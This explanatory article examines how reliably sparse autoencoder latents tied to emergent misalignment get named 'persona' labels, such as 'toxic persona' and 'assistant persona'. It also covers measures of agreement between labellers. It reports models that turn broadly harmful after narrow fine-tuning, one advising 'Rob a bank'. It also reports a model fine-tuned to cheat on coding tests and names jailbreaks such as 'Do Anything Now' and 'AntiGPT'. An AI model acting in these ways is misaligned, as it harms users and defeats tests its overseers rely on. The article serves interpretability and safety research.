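# Reliability of Persona Labels on Sparse Autoencoder Latents

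## What a latent, a persona and a label are

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few units, called latents, chosen from thousands or millions. After training, a latent has an index number but no name. Researchers, sometimes using language models, then study when it is active and what it does, and write a short description called a label. A persona latent is one whose label names a character that the language model can play, such as a villain or a sarcastic adviser. AI safety researchers have used persona latents to explain why a model that learns one narrow bad habit can start to behave badly in other situations, and this explanation depends partly on the labels.

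### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the result of the computation so far is a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one number often rises for several unrelated things.

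A sparse autoencoder looks for more readable units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the baseline version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(E\,(x - b) + c\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = D\,z + b$$

Here x is the activation, z lists how active each latent is, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the encoder matrix E and the decoder matrix D, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many latents at once, with λ setting the balance. A later variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k most active latents on each token. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a TopK autoencoder on OpenAI's GPT-4o,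 with 2.1 million latents and 64 of them active per token.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers, there are three latents, k is 1 and all offsets are zero. The latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses these same directions, so it scores each latent by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the products. For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, and TopK keeps only the third latent, with its score of 5.

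| Token | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |
| second | (2, 0.1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| third | (0.2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |

The column for latent 3 lists its activations on the three tokens, which are 5, 0 and 0. Its direction, (0.6, 0.8), is the same for every token. Steering means adding a multiple of that direction to a token's vector while the model runs. At strength 2, the second token's vector changes from (2, 0.1) to (3.2, 1.7), and every later layer computes from the changed vector.

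In the toy case, the encoder and decoder use the same weights. Real autoencoders learn separate weights for each, although Gao and colleagues initialize the two as copies. A label can therefore be right about what makes a latent active but wrong about what adding its direction does, or the reverse.

The training objective also does not reward latents for being meaningful. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent bad generalisation by blocking latents, cites the decomposition into directions as its reason for treating single latents as meaningful. That is a reasonable working assumption, but good reconstruction does not establish it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no structure.

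### Emergent misalignment and model diffing

Most persona latents with a published name come from research on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on narrow bad data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes and the models then gave toxic answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing, did not have this effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance and then answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank."

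Researchers measure the effect as a misalignment rate, the share of sampled answers that a grading model marks as misaligned, but they use different cut-offs. Wang and colleagues grade answers to 44 prompts on a five-point scale of how evil they are and count the top two grades as misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, count answers with an alignment score below 30 and a coherence score of at least 70, and report rates between 26.8% and 34.5% for three fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model. These rates are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' because the two papers use different scales.

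Model diffing is the search for what fine-tuning changed inside the model. Wang and colleagues run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and rank the latents by how much their average activation rose. They steer with the top 1,000 and keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment while the answers stay mostly coherent. They interpret those ten only after selecting them, so the labels play no part in finding the latents and can't be credited with the success of the search.

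The recipe assumes that one autoencoder fits both models. This assumption has decent support. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing capabilities and created few new ones. Other groups use crosscoders, which learn latents for two models jointly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used this method to find a latent whose direction raises misalignment when added and lowers it when subtracted.

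Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad car advice can lead a model to recommend bank robbery because of the characters it learned during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection. Some of these characters are malicious or sarcastic. On their account, amplifying one of them makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training favours that character, and its other habits appear too. In one experiment that fits this explanation well, they steered the original GPT-4o with the latent they call "toxic persona" and changed nothing else. The model then predicted every incorrect-advice dataset better and almost every correct-advice dataset worse.

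Wang and colleagues also saw strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the simpler explanation that fine-tuning wears away the model's safety training cannot fully explain the misalignment.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, generalise the idea. They propose that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. On this account, the broad misalignment disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code because a person who writes it on request is only following instructions. They also note a weakness in the evidence. Representations kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later. If so, researchers will mostly find the pretrained ones and overrate the hypothesis. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter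 statement of the same view, expresses confidence that persona selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that it is a complete account.

### The evidence behind a label

Labellers most often start with a latent's top activating examples, the passages in a large text collection on which it is most active, and look for what these passages share. In experiments on GPT-2, the research group EleutherAI found in 2024 that labels written from the strongest examples alone are too narrow, and that a sample from the latent's whole range of activity gives better ones. Persona latents are harder to label. Wang and colleagues note that many of theirs track some property of a long stretch of text, and that the individual tokens on which they are most active have no obvious link to the concept. The labeller has to judge the passage as a whole, which leaves more room for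 interpretation than labelling a latent that is active on, say, the names of months.

In automated explanation, a language model called the explainer reads the passages and writes the label. The method began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Those were the model's own units, since sparse autoencoders were not yet in common use. EleutherAI's version marks the active tokens in each passage and prompts the explainer to identify what they have in common. Given "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", an explainer should produce something like "idioms". Another model can then test the label by using it to predict where the latent is active. Much of the method's appeal is its low cost. EleutherAI put the price of labelling 1.5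 million latents with an open model at about $1,300. OpenAI's announcement of the original work acknowledged that the explanations describe a correlation between text and activity, may fail on unfamiliar text, and leave out the unit's effects later in the model.

The logit lens describes a latent by its effect on the model's output. It multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. EleutherAI describes a latent that was active on an uninformative mixture of function words and punctuation, but whose top tokens were "her", "she" and "herself". The explainer could produce a sensible explanation once it had that list.

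Steered answers are the most direct evidence about behaviour. The experimenter adds the latent's direction at every token, asks the model questions and reads the replies. It is hard to choose a strength that changes the answers without turning them into gibberish, so Wang and colleagues raise it only as long as at most 10% of answers are incoherent. OpenAI concedes that the method can still feel like a "blunt instrument".

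Labels drawn from activating text are input-side, and labels drawn from the logit lens or steered answers are output-side. Researchers often combine the two in a published name without reporting how much each contributed.

### Three claims in one name

Anyone who calls a latent "toxic persona" makes three claims about it:

1. It is active on a certain kind of text.
2. Adding its direction causes a certain kind of behaviour.
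3. It stands for a character, and not for a topic such as violence, a tone such as contempt or a trait such as cruelty.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the claim about text and the claim about behaviour separately. Its observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Its intervention test checks whether the neuron causally affects how the model handles that concept.

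The text on which a latent is active does not always predict its effect on the model's output. EleutherAI's pronoun latent promotes a clear set of words that nobody could have guessed from the text on which it is active. A latent could also be active whenever a villain speaks but have no effect under steering, because the later layers do not use its direction. Even when a latent's activity and its steering effect both match a trait, the latent may not represent a character. Marks and colleagues cite latents for secrecy, sycophancy and sarcasm that are active on text in which people show those traits, and that bring out the same traits in the assistant under steering. "Sarcasm" fully describes such a latent, while calling it a "sarcastic persona" adds the claim that it represents a character, which needs more evidence. Finally, a latent could track one particular speaker through both calm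 and vicious passages and have no effect under steering, in which case "persona" would be right but the rest of the label would be wrong.

The claim about character is the hardest to check, because the usual evidence, such as a villain's speech, usually combines the character with a violent subject and a contemptuous tone. To tell which of these a latent responds to, a researcher needs text in which they occur separately, such as a villain making polite conversation, a gentle narrator describing a massacre, or a vicious restaurant review. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind. Their latent is more active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions) that assign the model a new personality than on jailbreaks that do not, though the two kinds of prompt may also differ in tone.

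The word "persona" has no fixed meaning. Marks and colleagues use it for a simulated character with beliefs and goals. Wang and colleagues say in one place that their latent represents a character rather than a trait, but in another they define a persona as a consistent "behavioral, epistemic and/or stylistic quality" of a model's responses. By that definition, a steady sarcastic style is a persona, so their claim that the latent represents a character means almost nothing.

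### Reliability, validity and added value

A label is reliable if repeating the work with another person, another explainer, fresh examples or a different kind of evidence gives the same answer, and valid if that answer is right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could in principle refute, which roughly amounts to asking for both reliability and validity.

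A label can be reliable without being valid. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" is too broad. Ten explainers could all write "the word stop" and all be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because when two labels are incompatible, at least one is wrong.

But deciding whether two labels disagree takes some judgement. Wang and colleagues call one latent "toxic persona", while OpenAI calls it "misaligned persona" in its own announcement. The two names could be read as synonyms, but a reader who had seen only one of them might expect insults from a "toxic" persona or sabotage from a "misaligned" one.

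A label's added predictive value is separate from its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that the rise in this latent's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. That result does not depend on the latent's name, because the calculation uses only activations. The label adds predictive value if a person who has both the label and the activations predicts better than a person who has only the activations, for instance about new prompts or about behaviour that nobody has measured. Even an accurate label may add nothing if the activations already provide the same information. A partly wrong label may still help. For example, "toxic persona" could prompt someone to check a model for threats and find them, even if the latent turned out to track a tone of voice.

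## How the best-known persona latents were named

The name "toxic persona" comes from a list of ten latents that Wang and colleagues published in June 2025. They kept the name in the abstract when the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They had trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to chat. To name a latent, they looked at its top activating examples in two public datasets, WebText (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (real conversations with chatbots). They combined their own reading with automated explanations by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the top tokens from the logit lens.

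The team interpreted the ten latents only after selecting them by steering, so the labellers could have known what a latent did to the model before they read its passages. People who expect something sinister are probably quicker to find it in an ambiguous passage.

### The ten GPT-4o latents

Each latent's number is its rank by average increase in activation across nine misaligned models. The list is ordered from the strongest steering effect to the weakest, and it includes none of the nine latents ranked above #10.

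| Latent | Short name | Longer description | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | /car, allot, killing, attackers, executions, freeing |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | bad-advice satire encouraging unethical or reckless schemes | align, preferably, mission, compose, cycles |
| #31 | sarcasm/satire | sarcasm and satire tone in reported speech | fake, Pam, pretend, Galileo |
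| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic fan-fiction action and comedic Q&A banter | magically, idiot, rob, hollywood, scheme |
| #340 | "what not to do" | sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | polar, misuse, prematurely, dishonest |
| #274 | conflict in fiction | fan-fiction snippets of diverse pop-culture franchises | punish, creepy, sinister, twisting |
| #401 | misc. fiction/narration | mixed-genre textual corpus | liberated, rehabilitation, otherwise, rescued |
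| #249 | understatement | downplayed significance in fictional narratives | casually, harmless, ordinary, accident |
| #269 | scathing review | snarky negative entertainment and experience reviews | miserable, pathetic, dreadful, lousy |
| #573 | first person narrative | English first-person reflective prose and dialogue | relish, joy, paradox, embrace |

Some of these names are better supported than others. "Scathing review" has about the strongest support a label of this kind can have, because someone who saw only the tokens could come close to guessing it, and the passages fit it too. "Understatement" is nearly as well supported. The tokens don't suggest "sarcastic advice", so that name depends entirely on how someone read the passages.

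The description of #401, "mixed-genre textual corpus", is one of the vaguest. It fits almost any sample of text, so it is hard to disprove or to use for prediction. The latent's tokens about rescue and rehabilitation suggest that the labellers may have missed a narrower concept. The description of #573 would fit most diaries and many blogs, while its tokens hint at somebody enjoying something. Both latents are on the list because of their effects under steering, and "unknown" might have been a fairer name for either. The paper deserves credit for printing these weak descriptions as they are. The short name of #274 includes "conflict", which appears nowhere in the longer description and may come from tokens such as "punish" and "sinister".

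Only one of the ten short names contains the word "persona", but Wang and colleagues group #89, #31 and #55 together as "sarcastic persona" latents. They do so because all three seem related to acting consistently as a sarcastic character and, in chat data, are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant.

The passages they print support this unevenly. For #31, all three web passages contain the word "sarcastic" or "sarcasm", as in a report that a politician was "adopting a sarcastic tone". All three chat passages are requests that use the word "sarcastic" in asking for an article or satirical piece. A latent for mentions of sarcasm, or for sarcasm as a writing style, would produce the same examples, and neither is a character. The chat passages for #89 are hardly sarcastic, and "bad advice" would describe them better. In one, the model plays a game of giving the opposite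 of the right answer, and in another it turns good advice in Spanish into the worst possible advice.

The evidence for a character is strongest for #55. In one chat passage, the model keeps up the voice of a sarcastic biology teacher over several turns. The "in fiction" part of the latent's name has weaker support, because one of the web passages looks like a blogger's account of an awkward conversation about a disability, and another looks like a reporter's conversation with an acquaintance about the European Union.

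The directions of the latents also provide some evidence for the grouping that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Wang and colleagues computed how closely the directions of the ten latents line up, and the four most similar, #89, #31, #55 and #340, all have sarcasm in their descriptions. These latents probably share something, but the geometry can't show whether it is a character, a tone or a habit of reversing the truth.

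A second experiment in the same paper shows how much choice is involved in calling a latent a "persona". Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests and repeated the search. They found a latent that is highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another, and called it "deception", though "deceiver persona" would have fit as well. They don't explain in the paper why they named this latent after a behaviour when they had named one that is active on villains after a character.

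### The case for latent #10

In the list of ten, the longer description of #10 is "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", which does not mention a character. An appendix gives five pieces of evidence for the step to "toxic persona":

1. On pretraining documents, the latent is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.
2. On real chats, it is most active on jailbreak prompts, on the answers to them, and on passages that the user has flagged as offensive or controversial.
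3. Among jailbreak prompts, it is most active on those that try to change the assistant's character.
4. When the researchers add its direction, GPT-4o answers in the style of a comically evil character.
5. The logit lens links its direction to tokens about killing, attacks and executions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the latent corresponds to toxic or intentionally harmful expression. They add that its consistent relation to scenarios with distinct characters suggests a simulated character with stable traits rather than a single trait. Only some of the five pieces of evidence for "toxic" therefore also support "persona".

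The web passages are ambiguous. The best-known one is a transcript of two German airmen in the Second World War laughing about the places they had attacked, which combines speakers of bad character with violence and a callous tone. Wang and colleagues also print a mocking history of Texas, with no quoted speaker in the part shown, and a news item about an award for sexist remarks.

OpenAI's announcement presents the airmen alongside two other passages, both apparently from fan fiction, that fit the character reading better. In one, a young woman plans to trap Harry Potter into marriage. Her words are mild, and only the context makes her a schemer. OpenAI writes that the context establishes the speakers as morally questionable. If that holds generally, it supports "character". But OpenAI also heads the three passages "Nazi war criminal", "Fiction villain" and "Misogynist", and a reader who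 sees those headings first will naturally look for a type of person. The other fan-fiction passage is about a man with a four-step method for seducing women, so the two passages may be where "dysfunctional relationships" came from. That half of the description plays no part in the later argument.

One of the chat passages clearly sets up a character, a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. Another contains racist jokes, and a third contains a request to make some text more offensive, but neither of these toxic passages involves a particular character.

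Steered answers also can't show whether the latent represents an evil character or just violent content. The evaluation prompts include questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and any model that answers in the first person with violent content will sound like an evil character, whether or not it represents one. If anything, the logit lens supports the content reading, because "killing" and "executions" are topics. The token list also includes "/car", "allot" and "freeing", so it is less uniform than its summary suggests.

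The comparison between kinds of jailbreak is the only one of the five designed to separate a character from harmful content in general. It provides some evidence for a persona, because the other jailbreaks also ask for forbidden material. The label "toxic" is therefore well supported, while "persona" is a reasonable hypothesis that depends mainly on this comparison.

Wang and colleagues note that in the passages for #10, the tokens with the highest activation are often not the ones that most clearly show the bad behaviour. An explainer that reads the airmen's transcript could therefore label the latent as war, laughter, quoted speech or cruelty.

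### How "explanatory content" became the "assistant persona"

The other well-known name, "assistant persona", belongs to latent #−1, whose activation fell most in misaligned models. Tom Dupré la Tour gives the fullest account of it in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025). The post first lists the latent as "explanatory content", with top tokens such as "Generally", "Suggestions" and "Depends". GPT-5 had read the web documents on which the latent is most active and described them as "instructional explanatory content". Dupré la Tour adds that the text is subjectively reminiscent of ChatGPT's default tone. After four further observations, the post renames the latent "assistant persona".

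In an August 2025 update to the paper, Wang and colleagues already list #−1 as "assistant persona", with the same longer description about instructional and consumer-oriented content. So OpenAI either introduced the name "explanatory content" later for the purpose of the argument or brought back an older name. Either way, it is a useful alternative because it describes the web evidence without mentioning a character.

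The most striking evidence for the new name is that #−1 is more active than any of the autoencoder's other latents, of which there are about two million, on the last token of the markers that open the assistant's turn in a chat. This firmly connects #−1 to the moment when the assistant starts to speak, but what it represents at that moment is less clear. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, measured at the same position because it holds rich information about the coming response, and they suspect that it especially favours latents that mean "about to say" something. A latent that meant "a helpful explanation is about to start" would also peak there.

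The comparison of speakers has a similar problem. OpenAI had the model answer the same questions once as an assistant and once as a user, and ranked latents by how much more active they were in the assistant's answers. #−1 ranked ninth out of two million, far above chance. But assistants explain things more than users do, so a latent for explanatory prose should also rank high. If several of the eight latents above #−1 were about lists, headings or polite advice, the comparison would mostly be measuring style, but the post does not name them.

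Steering with #−1 also changes style. GPT-5 described the answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when the researchers added the direction and as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when they subtracted it, and both descriptions are about the prose. Adding the direction also almost completely realigns misaligned models, which shows that the latent affects behaviour but is compatible with either name.

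The post mentions in passing that the latent is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a chat) and on "you" in the user's message. This may be the best evidence for "assistant", because both words refer to the assistant and neither explains anything. However, the activity is weak and comes from an example conversation. A better test would separate the assistant from its usual manner, for instance by having ChatGPT write a whimsical poem and having a pirate explain how to fix a tap. If the latent were active for the poem but inactive for the pirate, "assistant persona" would be the better name.

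The two lists also show how a label can change. In August, Wang and colleagues described #−66, "sad news", as obituaries and other news about grief. In December, the description became grief-filled notices and "deep remorse". The short name stayed the same, but remorse is a different idea from bereavement, and a more suggestive one for a latent that makes misaligned models behave well. Its tokens also include "unfortunately", which assistants often use to begin a refusal. Most of the other descriptions in the two lists match almost word for word, so the second list is a revision of the first, not an independent attempt at labelling.

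### Labels from Claude for Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen worked on this in May 2025 during the Anthropic Fellows Program and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar project. They studied two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Unlike OpenAI, they trained their autoencoders on the chat versions of the models, using a mix of about 70% pretraining text, 30% chats and 0.5% data of the kind that causes emergent misalignment.

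They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and recorded the average activation just before the assistant's answer, in the original and in the fine-tuned model. The difference between the two averages is a vector, Δ. They then scored each latent by the cosine similarity between Δ and the latent's direction d:

$$s = \frac{\Delta \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A score of 1 would mean fine-tuning moved the model exactly along the latent's direction, and a score of 0 would mean the two are unrelated. The highest score among the Llama latents they present is 0.134. Random directions in a space with Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically score around 0.016 in size, so this is about eight times larger than chance. They kept the 200 highest-scoring latents out of 131,072.

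For the labels, they ran the original model on 500,000 chats and 500,000 pretraining texts. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, received the eight strongest examples from each collection and wrote a description. The researchers also asked it to rate the latent's relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. They then went through the 200 latents by hand, helped heavily by Claude's descriptions, Claude's ratings and the measured effects of steering, and chose ten per model that they found particularly interesting. For some of these they wrote shorter names of their own:

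| Latent | Claude's description, shortened | The researchers' name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 87027 | jailbreak attempts and instructions to ignore safety rules or act unethically | evil persona |
| Llama 16205 | abusive relationships and manipulation, including educational discussion of them | psychological manipulation |
| Llama 33274 | "opposite" or "anti" framing, especially in jailbreaks | opposite |
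| Llama 127533 | discriminatory speech, especially prompts to role-play as a demographic group | about to output discriminatory content |
| Qwen 129593 | graphic violence, torture and sexual assault | cruelty / sadism |
| Qwen 89766 | villains in fiction who express evil goals | fictional villain |

The rating request could have primed Claude by revealing an interest in misalignment, leading it to describe neutral patterns in terms of their most alarming examples. One possible case is its description of Llama latent 117666 as detecting step-by-step instructions, with particularly strong activation on violent procedures disguised as villains' monologues. The latent may really activate more strongly on those passages, or it may respond to instructions in general and Claude gave too much weight to a few lurid examples. The post does not say whether Claude was asked for the description and the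 rating in the same prompt. Rerunning the explainer on the same passages without the rating request would be an easy way to test this.

The short names add interpretation to Claude's descriptions. Claude described 87027 as a detector of certain requests, but the researchers named it "evil persona", as if it were a character. They chose the name because the strongest examples were versions of the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak that tell the model to be evil, and because steering made Llama eager for chaos and destruction. The name for Qwen 129593 also came mostly from steering. Claude identified violence in the texts, and the researchers used the word "sadism" because the steered model described taking pleasure in other people's pain.

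The researchers named one latent "opposite" because it is active on opposites and antonyms in general. Its strongest examples include the "AntiGPT" jailbreak, which tells the assistant to play a character who contradicts its normal self. On that evidence alone, "rebel persona" would have been a natural name. This weakens the jailbreak evidence for GPT-4o's #10. A latent can be strongly active on prompts that assign a persona because of some ingredient of those prompts, and checking milder text may reveal that it represents an ordinary concept.

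The two teams' chat evidence is also less independent than it seems. Both searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for strong examples and found jailbreaks, and Arditi and Chen wrote their post after reading OpenAI's paper and took the phrase "misaligned persona" from it. Arditi and Chen's labels are harder to check because the public pages for these latents show only pretraining examples, while Claude was also given chats.

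In reply to a reader, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds per model. All ten Llama latents and five of the ten Qwen latents stayed among the 200 highest-scoring in every run. This is good evidence that the search finds the same latents again, but the repeat runs involved no new labelling. The researchers were also somewhat surprised that the chosen latents rose considerably in the model trained on good medical advice, though less than in the one trained on bad advice. A rise in an "evil persona" latent therefore does not by itself show that the training data were bad.

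### What the naming reports leave out

The newer *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives labels more influence over the result. The researchers studied four open models, including Llama and Qwen. They took explanations of latents from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, or had GPT-5-mini write them. They then read the explanations to select between 25 and 39 latents per model, and ran the main steering tests only on those. A latent with a dull or mistaken explanation therefore had little chance of selection, whatever it did in the model. Their best-known find is a latent in Google's Gemma 3 27B that they call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona".

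Vetter and colleagues also followed the two earlier projects in looking for jailbreaks and uncensored personas, toxic content, manipulation, and a mocking tone. Unsurprisingly, the same kinds of name appear again, some of them on latents that Arditi and Chen had already described in other words. Vetter and colleagues call the selection process expensive and subjective, and say that it may miss relevant latents whose explanations do not sound like misalignment.

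None of these reports gives the details needed to judge the labelling as a measurement. Wang and colleagues say that Dan Mossing led the analyses of top activating examples and persona jailbreaks, and that Dupré la Tour identified the toxic persona latent. The paper does not report how many people read the passages for each latent, whether any of them read without knowing the steering results, which words in a label came from o3, which names the team rejected, or how often two readers agreed. It says its code release contains evaluation prompts, graders and datasets. Arditi and Chen say that they chose their latents by human judgement, but their post gives no rate of agreement with each other or with Claude.

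These researchers do offer human checks of other judgements. Wang and colleagues read samples of high-scoring answers to confirm that the models their grader classed as misaligned really were. Vetter and colleagues cite no agreement figure for the labels, but they defend their grading model by citing another group's comparison of the same set-up with two human annotators. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 for one annotator and 0.75 for the other. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

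## How often independent labellers agree

No published study appears to have given the same persona latents to independent labellers and measured how often they chose the same name. Some researchers have instead compared labels for latents in general, and others have checked whether two people see the same effect in a steered answer. Two teams also labelled the same four persona latents about a year apart, each for its own purposes. Their labels agree on the subject of the text, but less well on whether the latent stands for a character.

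### Ways to measure agreement

The simplest way to compare free-text labels is to sort them into categories first. Two raters could read each latent's passages and mark it "persona" or "not persona". The share of latents on which they agree is easy to compute, but it flatters them when one category is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "not persona" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

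$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out the same number of each answer at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 latents like this:

| | B: persona | B: not persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: persona | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not persona | 5 | 85 | 90 |
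| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 latents. Each rater answers "persona" 10% of the time, so by chance both would say it for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of latents, and both would say "not persona" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa describes their agreement better than the raw 90% does, because they agree on only 5 of the 15 latents that either rater called a persona. If both had used the two answers equally often, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

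*Unsupervised extraction of local and global keywords from a single text* (2023) sets out the conventional scale, on which values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. A sample of 100 latents gives only a rough estimate. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for this example at about 0.12 to 0.77, from slight to substantial agreement.

Percentage agreement and kappa can differ greatly when a category is rare. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators used one tag so rarely that they agreed on its presence or absence 98.99% of the time, but their kappa was nearly zero. Persona latents are also rare, so high percentage agreement on a random sample of latents would be very little evidence that the labels are reliable.

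Sorting also loses detail, more of which can be kept by using sentence embeddings. A language model turns each label into a vector, and the cosine similarity between two vectors is used to measure how close the labels are in meaning. However, nobody knows what counts as a high score. All twenty of the descriptions that Claude wrote for Arditi and Chen begin "This feature detects", so any two of them would probably score as somewhat similar because of that shared opening alone. A sensible baseline would be the similarity between labels of unrelated latents.

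van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, give another reason for caution. They relabelled the same latents with different text collections, different samples of passages and a different explainer. The explanations stayed similar by two embedding-based measures, even where tests of how well they predicted the latent's activity gave very different results. Two labels can be close in wording while one is much better than the other.

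A language model can also judge similarity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a judge that compares each new description with a reference description and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The score is easier to interpret than a cosine, but the method assumes that the reference is correct. In the same paper, some new descriptions predicted activity better than the references did, so a low score may be due to a poor reference.

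### Three explainers and three experts

The most thorough study of agreement on labels in general is *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected three labels for each of the 16,384 latents in one autoencoder, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The labels came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers ran Llama themselves on 20 passages per latent, drawn from the latent's whole range of activity. They took the other two labels from Neuronpedia, where the models had received differently prepared input. Disagreements between labels could therefore come from differences in the input as well as differences between the models.

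To measure consensus, they split each label into phrases and group phrases with similar embeddings into clusters. Every explainer has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its phrases, so that a wordy explainer doesn't count for more. With N explainers, the consensus score is:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1}\,w_k$$

For each cluster k, n_k is the number of explainers with a phrase in it and w_k is the total weight of those phrases. A phrase that only one explainer wrote contributes nothing.

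Suppose one explainer writes "sarcastic praise", a second writes "mock enthusiasm" and "product reviews", and a third writes "fictional villains". The two sarcasm phrases form a cluster with a weight of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Because only two of the three explainers contributed to it, the cluster counts at half its weight, or 0.75, and dividing by three gives a consensus of 0.25. If the third explainer had written "ironic compliments" instead, the cluster would count at its full weight of 2.5, and the consensus would be 0.83, falling short of 1 only because of "product reviews".

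Scoring agreement by cluster works well when labels differ in subject. For persona latents it may overstate agreement, because "sarcastic remarks" and "a sarcastic character" would probably fall in the same cluster, and the score would then hide the disagreement that matters.

Kim and colleagues gave the labels, the passages and the consensus clusters to three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience. Each spent about two hours judging whether the explanations for a latent were adequate and, if not, what had gone wrong. The researchers judged machine-written explanations rather than naming the latents themselves, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same names.

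A classifier then extended each expert's decisions to the rest of the autoencoder:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a final category assigned by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy (no coherent pattern in the passages) | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Explanations missed a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explanations missed the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
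| Two latents split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these totals, between 45% and 51% of latents are well explained. The similarity of the three figures is limited evidence of agreement, because the classifier made more than 99% of the decisions. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, made a reference set of 233 latents to check the decisions. The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The classifier's decisions scored between 0.23 and 0.29. "About half the latents have good labels" is therefore a rough estimate, and the three experts could reach similar totals while disagreeing about many individual latents.

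Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, which is moderate to substantial agreement. The experts disagreed mostly about whether a latent was well explained or noisy, because they differed in how strict they were. One expert would accept a loose pattern where another saw none.

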